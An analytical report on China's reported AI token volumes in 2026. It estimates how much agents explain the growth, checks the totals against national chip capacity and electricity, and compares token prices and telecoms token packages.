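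A single OpenClaw session can use more than 200,000 tokens, and a heavy user can reach 50 million a day, according to TMTPost figures relayed by China Innovation Watch. These are press figures for extreme cases, not averages from a test. If the figure for heavy users is right, 800,000 of them would be enough to produce the official increase of 40 trillion tokens in daily use between December and March. Most people who installed the program at a public workshop probably used it far less.

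China Briefing's *China's Agentic AI Boom* calls that increase a "direct reflection" of a shift from occasional chatbot use to agents that run continuously. The timing makes this doubtful, because official volume had already reached 100 trillion tokens a day before OpenClaw became popular, and its monthly increase afterwards was hardly larger than in late 2025. Doubao's doubling time hardly changed either. A large effect from OpenClaw by March is hard to see in either series.

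OpenRouter's numbers also can't establish that OpenClaw had a large effect on the national total. Li's *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week* links OpenClaw to a surge on OpenRouter that took weekly volume to 22.7 trillion tokens in late March, or 3.2 trillion a day. Even if OpenClaw users in China had produced all of that volume, it would equal only 8 percent of the official increase.

The effect is easier to see at companies that sell access to models. KrASIA reports that Alibaba Cloud's revenue from tokens grew 15-fold in the first five months of 2026, which the company attributed to agents. Repeated input is cheap, so it adds less to revenue than to token counts, and the growth probably reflects much more than repeated input. Price increases may also have contributed.

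### How much of the growth agents can explain

The test results show that a small shift from chat to agents could greatly increase token use. Suppose that every task in early 2024 was a chat, and that an agent task uses 1,200 times as many tokens, as Bai and colleagues measured. If 1 percent of tasks moved to agents, total token use would grow 13-fold with no new users. If the number of tasks also rose tenfold, moving 8 percent of them to agents would increase token use about 1,000-fold.

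That result depends on assuming that the average agent task is similar to repairing software. With a ratio of 100, the middle value in Zheng's estimate, a tenfold rise in tasks would produce 1,000-fold growth only if agents took over every task. Much of the work people in China give agents, such as booking a hotel or summarising messages, may have a ratio closer to 100. No published sample of Chinese use appears to show the average.

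If An's statement applies to China at all, it implies a limit on how much of the growth agents can explain. Official daily volume in February 2026 was between 100 and 140 trillion tokens. If agents and people each used half of about 120 trillion, people alone used 60 trillion, 600 times the entire official volume of early 2024. Agents would then account for about half of the growth up to February 2026, and more users, longer conversations, reasoning models, video and wider official coverage would have to explain the rest.

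Dividing China's traffic between agents and people may also be inaccurate. A company such as ByteDance can run a model over millions of its own videos, with one call for each. This automated work is neither a conversation nor a 50-step agent task, and the coding experiments provide no estimate of its token use.

Call counts would help distinguish between these explanations. The NDA could compare the weekly uses companies report in its survey with their token totals, but it does not appear to have published this comparison.

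## Whether China's chips and electricity could supply the reported volume

Every token takes machine time and electricity to process, and China publishes figures for both. These figures provide a check on the token count that doesn't rely on company announcements. The check can show that a reported volume is too large for the country's equipment, but not that it is too small, since chips may be idle or busy with other work. China's chips could probably have processed 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026 with capacity to spare. To process 500 trillion a day in June, they would have had to work more efficiently than DeepSeek's chips did in early 2025, which is plausible.

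### Why writing a token costs more than reading one

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the input. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the system behind Moonshot's Kimi chatbot, explains that the model then processes all the input tokens in parallel, stores the intermediate results and produces the first token of the answer. In the second, called decode, the model writes the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it.

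The difference matters because a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory before it can calculate with them. One fetch can serve thousands of input tokens in prefill, but only one token per request in decode. Suppose the parameters take up 37 gigabytes, and the chip can read 3,000 gigabytes and do 1,000 trillion calculations a second. Fetching the parameters takes about 12 milliseconds, while the calculations for one token take less than a tenth of a millisecond. A chip generating text for a single user therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

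Providers reduce the waiting by writing answers to many requests at once, in a batch. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, give the data a chip must read for each output token as:

bytes per output token = M ÷ B + K × L

M is the size of the parameters in bytes, B is the number of requests in the batch, K is the number of bytes stored for each earlier token, and L is the average number of earlier tokens. A larger batch shrinks the first term but not the second, because each request has its own history. Long conversations and agent tasks therefore take a lot of hardware capacity to continue, even on a busy machine.

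How much more machine time it takes to write a token than to read one depends on the set-up. The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 96 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each group of eight chips could read 52,300 tokens a second or write 22,300, so writing a token took 2.3 times as much machine time as reading one.

The gap between reading and writing tokens was much wider for energy in a test reported in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026). The test gave a very small model 16 requests at once, each with about 4,000 input tokens. The batch used 1,190 joules when the answers were 10 tokens long and 5,930 joules when they were 512 tokens long. These totals imply about 0.6 joules for each token written and 0.02 for each token read, a ratio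 of about 30. A batch of 16 is small, so each written token took more energy than it would in a larger batch.

AI agents may read more than 100 tokens for each one they write. At 0.02 joules per token read and 0.6 per token written, reading would use most of the energy in such a task, unless the provider reused stored results. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that reading contributed negligibly to energy use, but that finding is a poor guide to agents because they read so much more than they write.

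### The calculations needed

A model does about two calculations per token, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models have 671 billion parameters but use only 37 billion of them for any one token. They therefore need about 74 billion calculations per token. For the March figure, that gives:

140 trillion × 74 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds = 120 billion billion calculations per second, or 120 EFLOPS

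The two figures for June 2026, 175 trillion and 500 trillion tokens a day, would need about 150 and 430 EFLOPS of useful computation. These estimates leave out the extra calculations that long inputs require.

Model size changes the result more than anything else. *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy cost of tokens, applies the same rule to models with between 1 billion and 405 billion active parameters. Processing 140 trillion tokens a day would need 3 EFLOPS at the smallest size and 1,300 EFLOPS at the largest. ByteDance's Doubao accounts for most of China's reported volume, so the true figure depends more on the size of ByteDance's models than on the size of DeepSeek's.

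Chinese agencies have published these figures for the country's AI computing capacity:

| Date | EFLOPS | Who gave the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | The academy's 2025 report on AI computing infrastructure |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | NDA | Xinhua |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | Industry ministry | Xinhua |
| End of June 2026 | 2,400 | Hu Jianbo, National Institute of Data Development | Internet Info Agency |
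| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | Industry ministry | Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* |

The ministry's June 2026 figure is 177 percent above the 788 EFLOPS of a year earlier, which matches the growth it reported. Hu's June figure also matches the growth he reported since the end of 2025. The two figures differ by about 10 percent. The useful work is a modest share of this capacity, at 7.5 percent of the end-2025 total for 140 trillion tokens a day and 20 percent of the ministry's June total for 500 trillion.

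The capacity figures for June 2025 and the end of 2025, and the ministry's total for June 2026, are in FP16, which stores each number in 16 bits. Many newer chips can do about twice as many calculations a second in FP8, which uses 8 bits, so the same equipment could do more inference than its FP16 rating suggests. Chip makers also quote a second FP16 rating, twice as high, that applies only when the model's numbers follow a special pattern with many zeros. If the national totals include these higher ratings, they overstate normal capacity.

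Calculations per second are also a poor measure of how fast a chip can generate tokens. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules, has about 15 percent of the H100's FP16 rating but faster memory. It therefore adds little to the national total of calculations per second, but it is well suited to decode, the stage in which a model generates its output.

### What real chips deliver

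A chip's rating is its peak performance, and chips serving real users fall well short of it. The best evidence comes from statistics DeepSeek published covering 24 hours in February 2025, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them from cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. They ran on an average of 1,814 H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China.

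Excluding cached tokens, the models processed 434 billion tokens, which would have needed 0.37 EFLOPS of useful work. That is 21 percent of the chips' combined FP16 rating of about 1.8 EFLOPS. Including cached tokens, each chip handled 428 million tokens a day. At that rate, 140 trillion tokens a day would take about 327,000 H800s.

The table shows the capacity China would need, based on DeepSeek's rate and the SGLang results. It uses an FP16 rating of 989 trillion calculations a second for each H100 or H800.

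| Basis | 140 trillion a day | 175 trillion a day | 500 trillion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful calculations only | 120 EFLOPS | 150 EFLOPS | 430 EFLOPS |
| DeepSeek's service in February 2025 | 320 EFLOPS | 400 EFLOPS | 1,160 EFLOPS |
| SGLang test, if every token were uncached input | 250 EFLOPS | 310 EFLOPS | 880 EFLOPS |
| SGLang test, if every token were output | 570 EFLOPS | 720 EFLOPS | 2,050 EFLOPS |

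DeepSeek's row is the most useful because it reflects a real mix of reading, writing and caching. On that basis, 140 trillion tokens a day would take 20 percent of China's capacity at the end of 2025, and 500 trillion would take 53 percent of its June 2026 capacity. The last row gives 94 percent of the June capacity, but it is unrealistic because most tokens are input.

The estimate depends heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek's users each received 20 to 22 tokens a second, slow enough to allow large batches. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, a test by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave each user 50 tokens a second and had no reuse between requests. Each chip processed 982 tokens a second. If that count includes input, 140 trillion tokens a day would need about 1,630 EFLOPS, slightly more than China's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

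The firm's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* is at the other extreme. It replays coding-agent sessions in which most of each request comes from cache. One Nvidia GB300 chip handled 82,770 tokens a second, so fewer than 20,000 of them could process 140 trillion a day. The two tests differ in model and chip as well as in caching, but together they show why it is hard to estimate the equipment needed from a token count alone.

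Caching helps only while the provider keeps the stored results. *没收过钱的DeepSeek，限个流就成罪人了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Chaping, says DeepSeek clears them after a few hours to a few days. It estimates that sending "hello" in a 200,000-character conversation that has been idle for a week puts as much load on the servers as 15 to 40 or more ordinary turns.

### The electricity needed

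One joule per token is a convenient starting point. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is 3.6 million joules, so the March figure gives:

140 trillion × 1 joule × 365 days ÷ 3.6 million = 14 billion kWh a year

The result is 18 billion kWh for 175 trillion tokens a day and 51 billion kWh for 500 trillion. By comparison, China's internet data services had used over 60 billion kWh in 2026 as of a report on 17 September, up more than 40 percent from a year earlier. CCTV Finance's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026) attributes these figures to the China Electricity Council, an industry body. If the total covers January to August, it implies about 90 billion kWh for the full year. Those services also include ordinary websites, storage and AI training, so inference accounts for only part of that electricity.

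Measurements of joules per token differ by a factor of more than 20:

| Measurement | Joules per token | 140 trillion a day, billion kWh a year | 500 trillion a day, billion kWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, chat on a B200 | 0.15 | 2 | 8 |
| DeepSeek's service in February 2025 (estimate) | 0.2 to 0.28 | 3 to 4 | 10 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 on H20s, best run | 0.58 | 8 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200s | About 2 | 28 | 101 |
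| DeepSeek-R1 on B200s, long reasoning | 2.4 | 34 | 120 |
| 65-billion-parameter model on H100s, few optimisations | 3.5 | 50 | 177 |

The first row comes from *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measured 46 models in 1,858 configurations. One Qwen model used twice as much energy per token on hard problems as in chat, because longer answers filled the memory and forced smaller batches. Increasing the batch size could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. The figures cover only the AI chips, which account for 50 to 70 percent of a data centre's energy, so the total energy per token is 1.4 to 2 times as high.

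The same adjustment gives a rough energy figure for DeepSeek's service. An H800 draws up to 700 watts, so each chip would account for 1,000 to 1,400 watts with cooling and other equipment included. Dividing the service's total energy use by all 776 billion tokens gives 0.2 to 0.28 joules per token.

The H20 test, *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025), comes from a small vendor. Its best run used 0.16 kWh per million tokens, while a run that handled one short request at a time used 5.16 kWh, about 32 times as much. The 2-joule figure, which includes the data centre's overheads, comes from *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* by Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026). The R1 figure is calculated from *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), which gives 7.45 watt-hours for an average answer of 11,287 tokens. The last figure comes from *Position*, which also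 gives about 1.1 joules for an optimised model on the same chip.

Some of the larger figures for energy per token come from dividing all the energy by output tokens alone, so they greatly overstate the energy needed for a total that is mostly input. An estimate needs separate figures for input and output tokens, which *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) calculates, but the official total doesn't separate the two. The mix of input and output is known for DeepSeek's service, and at its rate of energy use per token, even 500 trillion tokens a day would use only 11 to 16 percent of the electricity estimated for internet data services in 2026.

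Older or less efficient chips would raise that share. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* cites tests in which the GB300 produced up to 25 times as many tokens per watt as chips of the H100's generation, so results from the newest chips do not apply to most of China's stock. The 25-fold figure is a best case, and it comes from the company that sells the chips.

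Video could also raise the energy used per token. Chung and colleagues found that generating one video took between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules. If a provider counted each video as 100,000 tokens, that would be 0.26 to 11.6 joules per token.

### Signs of a chip shortage

Several Chinese providers have limited use because they lacked computing capacity. In mid-November 2026, DeepSeek began restricting its free app and website, according to Yicai's *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026). Users could no longer continue some long conversations that they had left for several days, and could enter only about 40,000 characters at once. Some users reached their limit in under two hours. In a notice in the app, DeepSeek attributed the restrictions to insufficient computing power.

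DeepSeek's status page had also recorded at least five partial outages or faults since the start of October, including one on 15 October that lasted five hours. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors in July that computing resources were the real limit on his team.

The limits did not apply to customers who pay for the API. The limits show that DeepSeek had too few chips for everything it wanted to do, including training, but a company can ration a free service while processing more tokens than ever. Weekly use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model on OpenRouter rose from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in the second week of November.

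The industry ministry put utilisation of China's computing facilities at 71.4 percent at the end of June, Xinhua reports, so national figures do not show a simple shortage. But that figure covers all computing facilities, not only those for AI, and a facility can be in use while its chips run at a small fraction of their rated speed. Spare capacity may also be in the wrong place or consist of chips that run large models badly. Demand peaks during the day, and DeepSeek moved machines from inference to research and training at night, according to Atlas Cloud's copy of the DeepSeek text.

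US export controls limit China's supply of the best chips. Chinese companies had avoided some of these controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The rule came too late to affect the March or June token figures, and DeepSeek's limits began a few days before it took effect.

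Huawei is the main domestic alternative. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, which uses Huawei chips, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. But Huawei's chips do run current models. Shan and colleagues report that Huawei supported DeepSeek V4 on its Ascend chips from the day of release. In December, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

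### How Mooncake serves more requests

When new chips are scarce, providers can try to get more tokens from the ones they have. In November 2026, CCTV Finance presented the Mooncake system as a remedy for the shortage (*我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿 AI算力紧张有新解法*, carried by Eastmoney, 2026). Moonshot and Tsinghua University developed Mooncake to run Kimi.

If the same chips handle both stages of inference, a long document that arrives for reading can hold up answers they are already writing for other people. Mooncake assigns the two stages to separate groups of machines and keeps a shared store of earlier results in ordinary memory and on disks. A request goes through four steps:

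1. A scheduler chooses one machine to read the input and another to write the answer. It favours a reading machine that can quickly obtain stored results for the start of the input.
2. The reading machine loads those results and processes only the part of the input that is new.
3. It sends its results to the writing machine, starting before it has finished reading.
4. The writing machine adds the request to its current batch and produces the answer.

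The writing machines can then run large batches without interruptions, and the reading machines can split a very long input among themselves. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) extends this division of work to chips from different makers. This could help Chinese providers that own a mixture of chips, since reading needs fast calculation and writing needs memory.

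Kimi suited the design well. In an hour of its traffic that Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled for their first report on Mooncake, the average request had 8,590 input tokens and only 182 output tokens. Even an unlimited store could have supplied at most about 55 percent of the blocks that requests needed, because more than half of all blocks were never reused.

The first report found that Mooncake let Kimi handle 75 percent more requests and raised throughput by up to 525 percent in some simulations. CCTV Finance used both results but did not mention that the larger one was simulated. The 2025 paper reported that the gain in actual service had reached 115 percent on A800 chips and 107 percent on H800s, compared with Moonshot's previous systems.

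Little of this gain was still available in late 2026, because the 140 trillion figure already included much of it. Alibaba and its affiliate Ant had adopted Mooncake by November 2024, and Nvidia used it in its own inference software, according to *Mooncake disaggregated architecture for LLM inference*, a presentation on the project. The SGLang test also separated the two stages.

The 2025 paper also gives a reason not to treat DeepSeek's efficiency as typical. It describes Mooncake as running on thousands of machines and processing over 100 billion tokens a day. With 2,000 machines, that would be 50 million tokens per machine per day. DeepSeek's machines averaged 3.4 billion, almost 70 times as many. The Kimi figure is a minimum and may be out of date, but the gap is too large to ignore.

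### How many tokens China could process

The most generous limit is what China could process if every chip ran inference at its full FP16 rating. With 2,185 EFLOPS and 74 billion calculations per token, that would have been about 2,550 trillion uncached tokens a day in June 2026, far more than either June figure.

A more realistic estimate has to allow for training and unused capacity. There appears to be no official figure for the share of capacity used for training, so this estimate assumes half. Applying the 71.4 percent utilisation rate to the other half leaves 780 EFLOPS for inference, which could process about 340 trillion tokens a day at DeepSeek's February 2025 rate. The same method gives 245 trillion for the end of 2025, well above the 140 trillion reported for March.

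The June estimate falls between the two reported figures but is too imprecise to support one over the other. Reaching 500 trillion would require about 1.5 times as many tokens per chip as DeepSeek achieved. Shan and colleagues found that better software alone raised one chip's output by a factor of about 1.7 in six weeks. A larger share of cached tokens, which is typical of agents, would raise the total further. But many Chinese providers probably run their chips less efficiently than DeepSeek did, and training may take more than half of the computing capacity.

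The lower figure is also possible. At DeepSeek's rate, 175 trillion tokens a day would have used about half of the 780 EFLOPS. That is slightly at odds with the reports of shortage, but those could reflect demand from training, inefficient chips or a lack of the newest chips.

The use of chips abroad makes even the generous limit less reliable. If ByteDance or another company rents chips in Malaysia, for example, its announced token total may include the tokens those chips process, but China's capacity and electricity figures would not include the chips.

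## What tokens sell for and how the government wants them traded

At 1 yuan per million tokens, roughly what China's telecoms companies charge, 140 trillion tokens a day would bring in 51 billion yuan a year. Actual revenue is probably much lower, mainly because companies use most of the tokens in their own products or give them away in free apps. Officials want the token to become a standard unit for pricing and trading AI services, but a token from one model can be worth far more than a token from another.

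### How providers charge

Developers who use a model through its API usually pay one price for new input, a much lower one for cached input and a higher one for output. In early September 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed the V4-Pro model at $1.32 per million tokens of new input, $0.044 for cached input and $3.96 for output. These prices applied during busy periods, from 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. Beijing time on weekdays, and were halved at all other times.

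The price a customer pays per token therefore depends on the task. Yicai's *DeepSeek不再白菜价？API最高涨11倍* (2026) gives V4-Pro's prices in yuan before and after an increase on 17 August. The table applies these prices to three of the requests described earlier, on the assumption that all repeated input comes from the cache.

| Request | Tokens | Cost at busy times after the increase | Per million tokens after | Per million tokens before |
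|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question with a short answer | 500 | 0.01 yuan | 20 yuan | 4.8 yuan |
| Conversation of ten questions | 27,500 | 0.11 yuan | 3.8 yuan | 0.89 yuan |
| Agent taking 50 steps | 2,975,000 | 2.50 yuan | 0.84 yuan | 0.18 yuan |

The agent's tokens cost on average about one twenty-fourth as much as the single question's, because nearly all of them are cached input. Without caching, the agent's task would cost 27 yuan. Even at the lower cached rate, repeated input makes up a third of the agent's bill after the increase, and DeepSeek (2026) notes that such input often accounts for a large share of agents' costs.

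Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee and rarely see these prices. By May 2026 Chinese providers had replaced unlimited use with an allowance of tokens or similar units, according to *集体涨价，大模型开始找你“要钱”* (2026), by the technology outlet Zhidongxi. Entry plans cost up to 50 yuan a month, the main plans 80 to 200 yuan and plans for heavy users 500 yuan or more.

Most consumers pay nothing. DeepSeek kept its app and website free when it raised its API prices in August. When ByteDance began testing a paid version of Doubao in the spring, a complaint that Doubao was stupid and still charged money became a trending topic. Providers also give free tokens to developers. Xiaomi offered 100 trillion in a promotion, as many as the country processed in a day at the end of 2025, according to the official count.

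### Chinese and American prices

The table compares DeepSeek's prices in early September with American prices from August, which come from Huxiu's *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (2026).

| Model | New input, dollars per million tokens | Output, dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.22 (0.44 at busy times) | 0.66 (1.32 at busy times) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.66 (1.32 at busy times) | 1.98 (3.96 at busy times) |
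| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Google Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.00 | 20.00 |

Chinese models were no longer cheaper in every case. At busy times, Luna cost less than DeepSeek's cheaper model, and Gemini 3.7 Flash cost less than V4-Pro. Output from GPT-5.6 Sol still cost 5 to 10 times as much as V4-Pro's, depending on the time of day. In May, Zhidongxi had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost more than 40 times as much as V4-Pro for long inputs.

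The price gap narrowed as American companies cut or held their prices while Chinese companies raised theirs. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent in the summer and Sol's by at least 20 percent in August. Google priced Gemini 3.7 Flash at half as much as the previous version, and Anthropic cancelled a planned 50 percent increase for Sonnet 5.

Chinese models have much lower average list prices than foreign ones. ScienceNet's *信通院报告* (2026) describes an October monitoring report for which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology converted companies' price lists to a common basis. The average price of Chinese models rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, presumably per million tokens. Typical foreign models released in 2026 averaged about 117.8 yuan, nearly nine times as much. Part of the rise in China may come from newer, larger models replacing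 smaller ones, so a customer who stayed with the same model did not necessarily pay twice as much.

### The price war and the increases of 2026

In May 2024 ByteDance offered its main Doubao model to businesses at 0.8 yuan per million tokens, and other companies' prices quickly fell. The table uses DeepSeek's prices to show what happened next, drawing on an older DeepSeek price list, CloudZero's record of V4-Pro's original price, DeepSeek's API page from before the August increase, and the September list.

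| Model and period | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, 2025 | $0.07 | $0.27 | $1.10 |
| R1, 2025 | $0.14 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| V4-Pro, price before the discount | $0.0145 | $1.74 | $3.48 |
| V4-Pro, after the 75 percent cut | $0.0036 | $0.435 | $0.87 |
| V4-Pro from 17 August 2026, normal times | $0.022 | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| V4-Pro from 17 August 2026, busy times | $0.044 | $1.32 | $3.96 |

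DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Pro in April 2026 and soon discounted it by 75 percent. On 22 May it announced that the discount would become permanent. Zhidongxi reports that DeepSeek had reduced its cost per token by 73 percent by improving its software and using Chinese chips, so the discount roughly matched its savings. In June Xinhua's *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살* (2026) cited experts who expected such reductions to last because they came from better technology.

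DeepSeek changed direction within weeks. *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) reports that at the end of June the company announced a surcharge that would take V4-Pro's output price to $1.77 at busy times. A much larger increase in August took the busy-time output price above the original list price and raised the price of cached input to 12 times its previous level. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reports that the price of a million V4-Flash output tokens also rose, from $0.28 to $1.32 at busy times. DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate its resources more sensibly, which fits the shortage of computing capacity.

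V4-Pro's higher price lasted four weeks. On 10 September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash at lower prices, and from 14 September it sent all V4-Pro requests to the new model and charged the new rates. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) fell more than 8 percent on the day of the release, according to Bloomberg's *China's Deepseek Unveils V4.1-Flash Model* (2026).

Other companies had also raised prices. *中国大模型，不想只卖API了* (Li Mingming, 2026) reports that by November Zhipu had raised prices three times that year, MiniMax had doubled its API prices, and Moonshot had priced Kimi K3 at more than three times its predecessor's price. Video prices rose even faster. ByteDance changed the price of its Seedance 2.0 video model three times in less than a month, taking a 15-second clip from 0.65 yuan to about 5 yuan.

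Wang Jingyu, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Li Mingming that rising use after a price increase does not prove a company can set its own prices. He thought the real test would come when competition increased and computing capacity became easier to get. Prices showed signs of pressure by 11 November, China's biggest online shopping day, when Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud sold some token plans at half price (Eastmoney's *11月11日大模型厂商5折卖Token* (2026)).

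### Token packages from telecoms companies

In spring 2026 China's three main telecoms companies began selling tokens to the public much as they sell mobile data. They were the first operators to do so, according to GSMA Intelligence's *Telcos and the AI token economy*. People's Daily lists the exact token allowances in China Telecom's personal plans.

| China Telecom plan | Monthly price | Tokens included | Price per million tokens |
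|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 9.9 yuan | 10 million | 0.99 yuan |
| Standard | 29.9 yuan | 40 million | 0.75 yuan |
| Premium | 49.9 yuan | 80 million | 0.62 yuan |

These prices are low for ordinary questions, which few people need to pay for, but less attractive for agents. If China Telecom counts cached tokens in full, the light plan covers three of the 50-step tasks described above, at about 3 yuan each. The same task cost about 0.55 yuan through DeepSeek's API before August and 1.25 to 2.50 yuan after the price increase.

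The other two companies package tokens differently. China Unicom in Shanghai offers one-person businesses renewal prices from 1 yuan per million tokens, and bundles tokens with a cloud desktop and its own agent. Xinhua reports that China Mobile customers can get a cloud phone with an agent and 50 million tokens for about 60 yuan a month.

China Mobile's branch in Hubei charges by the call instead of by the token. A new customer pays 7.9 yuan for 18,000 calls in the first month or 39.9 yuan for 90,000. An agent that makes 50 calls would use about 0.02 yuan's worth of either allowance, even if those calls contained 3 million tokens. At China Telecom's light rate, the same tokens would cost more than 100 times as much. China Mobile probably sets other limits, but the difference shows that the companies have not yet agreed on a unit to sell.

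Cao Feng, who works on AI platforms at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told People's Daily that a telecoms package could replace separate accounts with several model companies. He expects phones, browsers and televisions to share one allowance. That would be convenient for customers, but the telecoms company would have to decide how many tokens of a cheap model equal one token of an expensive one.

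### What 140 trillion tokens a day could earn

A price of 1 yuan per million tokens gives a simple estimate of revenue:

140 trillion ÷ 1 million × 1 yuan × 365 days = 51 billion yuan a year

The two figures for June 2026, 175 trillion and 500 trillion tokens a day, would give 64 billion and 183 billion yuan. The academy's October report supports the larger figure. It puts daily use in June at about 500 trillion tokens, nearly four times the December level. That implies at least 125 trillion in December, but the NDA reported 100 trillion, so the academy was probably using a wider count. ScienceNet does not explain how the academy reached its figure, and CCTV Finance had reported the same number two months earlier.

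The estimate also depends heavily on what people use the tokens for. At V4-Pro's prices before August, 140 trillion tokens a day would have cost 9 billion yuan a year if they all came from 50-step agent tasks, and 245 billion if they all came from short questions.

At 1 yuan per million, the official total of 21,100 trillion tokens for 2025 would have been worth 21 billion yuan. IDC estimated that businesses paid 3.07 billion yuan for models on public clouds that year and used 1,944 trillion tokens. Their average price was 1.58 yuan per million, higher than the 1 yuan assumed above. The 21 billion yuan figure is still too high as an estimate of actual revenue, because IDC's market covered only 9 percent of the tokens in the official total.

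Much of the other 91 percent had no token price and earned nothing directly. Guosen estimates that ByteDance used more than 80 percent of Doubao's tokens internally in May 2025. Free chatbots used additional tokens, and organisations that run models on their own servers pay for chips and electricity instead of tokens. These tokens may still produce income indirectly, for example by improving advertising or keeping people in an app.

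If the share of tokens sold and the average price had stayed the same, 140 trillion tokens a day would have brought in about 7.4 billion yuan a year, a seventh of the simple estimate. That figure was probably too low by the summer of 2026. Li Mingming reports that Zhipu's annualised revenue reached about $1.6 billion in August and that MiniMax's exceeded $800 million. Their combined revenue is over 16 billion yuan a year, close to IDC's forecast of 18.6 billion yuan for the entire public cloud market in 2026.

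Annualised revenue figures need caution because companies usually calculate them by multiplying a recent month's revenue by 12. Zhipu's figure implies revenue of about $133 million in August, nearly as much as the 954 million yuan (about $140 million) it earned in the first half of the year. Growth that fast is possible, since Zhipu said token calls on its platform rose more than 40-fold between the start of the year and the end of August. But one exceptional month is a poor guide to a year's revenue. MiniMax earned 61 percent of its first-half revenue abroad.

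Even the simple estimate of 51 billion yuan is small compared with the industry's spending. ByteDance's capital spending could reach $70 billion in 2026, according to Huxiu. That is about nine times the estimate, although ByteDance also earns money from its investments through advertising and other businesses.

### Do lower prices increase total spending?

*词元(Token)经济的内涵特征、基本规律与发展策略* (Ouyang Rihui and Huang Zhixuan, 2026) argues that cheaper tokens lead customers to spend more in total. Better chips and software reduce the cost of inference, and companies pass on the saving. Customers then find uses that were too expensive before, and the extra volume spreads fixed costs over more tokens, which allows another price cut. One of the paper's examples is a game character that chats with players and uses 100,000 tokens an hour. If the price falls from $10 to $0.50 per million tokens, an hour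 of chat costs 5 cents instead of $1, and a developer can afford many more such characters.

For spending to rise, volume has to grow by a larger factor than the price falls. After a 75 percent price cut, a company needs four times the volume to earn the same revenue. Ouyang and Huang say that each 1 percent fall in price raises demand by far more than 1 percent, but they do not estimate the effect. They note that official volume grew more than 1,000 times in two years while prices fell about a hundredfold. If falling prices alone caused that growth, they would have raised spending more than tenfold.

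Price is a weak explanation for most of this growth. Doubao already cost 0.8 yuan per million tokens in May 2024. Two years later, DeepSeek's cheaper V4 model cost 1 yuan for new input, according to Beijing Business Today's *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比”* (2026). Ouyang and Huang cite a DeepSeek price of 0.02 yuan, but that is for cached input. Doubao's volume grew more than 1,000 times between those dates, while the price of new input for a cheap model changed little. The models had become far more capable, so customers were getting more for their money, and agents gave them new reasons to use the models.

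In 2026 spending rose even as many prices went up. Zhipu raised its API prices by 83 percent in the first quarter, yet token calls grew by 400 percent. Its first-half revenue was five times that of a year earlier, and MiniMax's was nearly four times. These results support Ouyang and Huang's prediction that spending will grow, but falling prices cannot be the reason in these cases. They cite Zhipu's increase as evidence that customers will pay more for a better service.

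Zhipu's gross margin on its API business, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, rose from −0.4 percent to 24.6 percent in a year. Zhipu said its inference cost per token had fallen by about 80 percent since the start of the year, and its list prices were up by 83 percent or more, so the margin should have been much higher. The most likely explanation for the gap is that customers used more cached tokens, which cost little to provide but also bring in little revenue. Some of the savings may also have come too late to affect much of the half-year.

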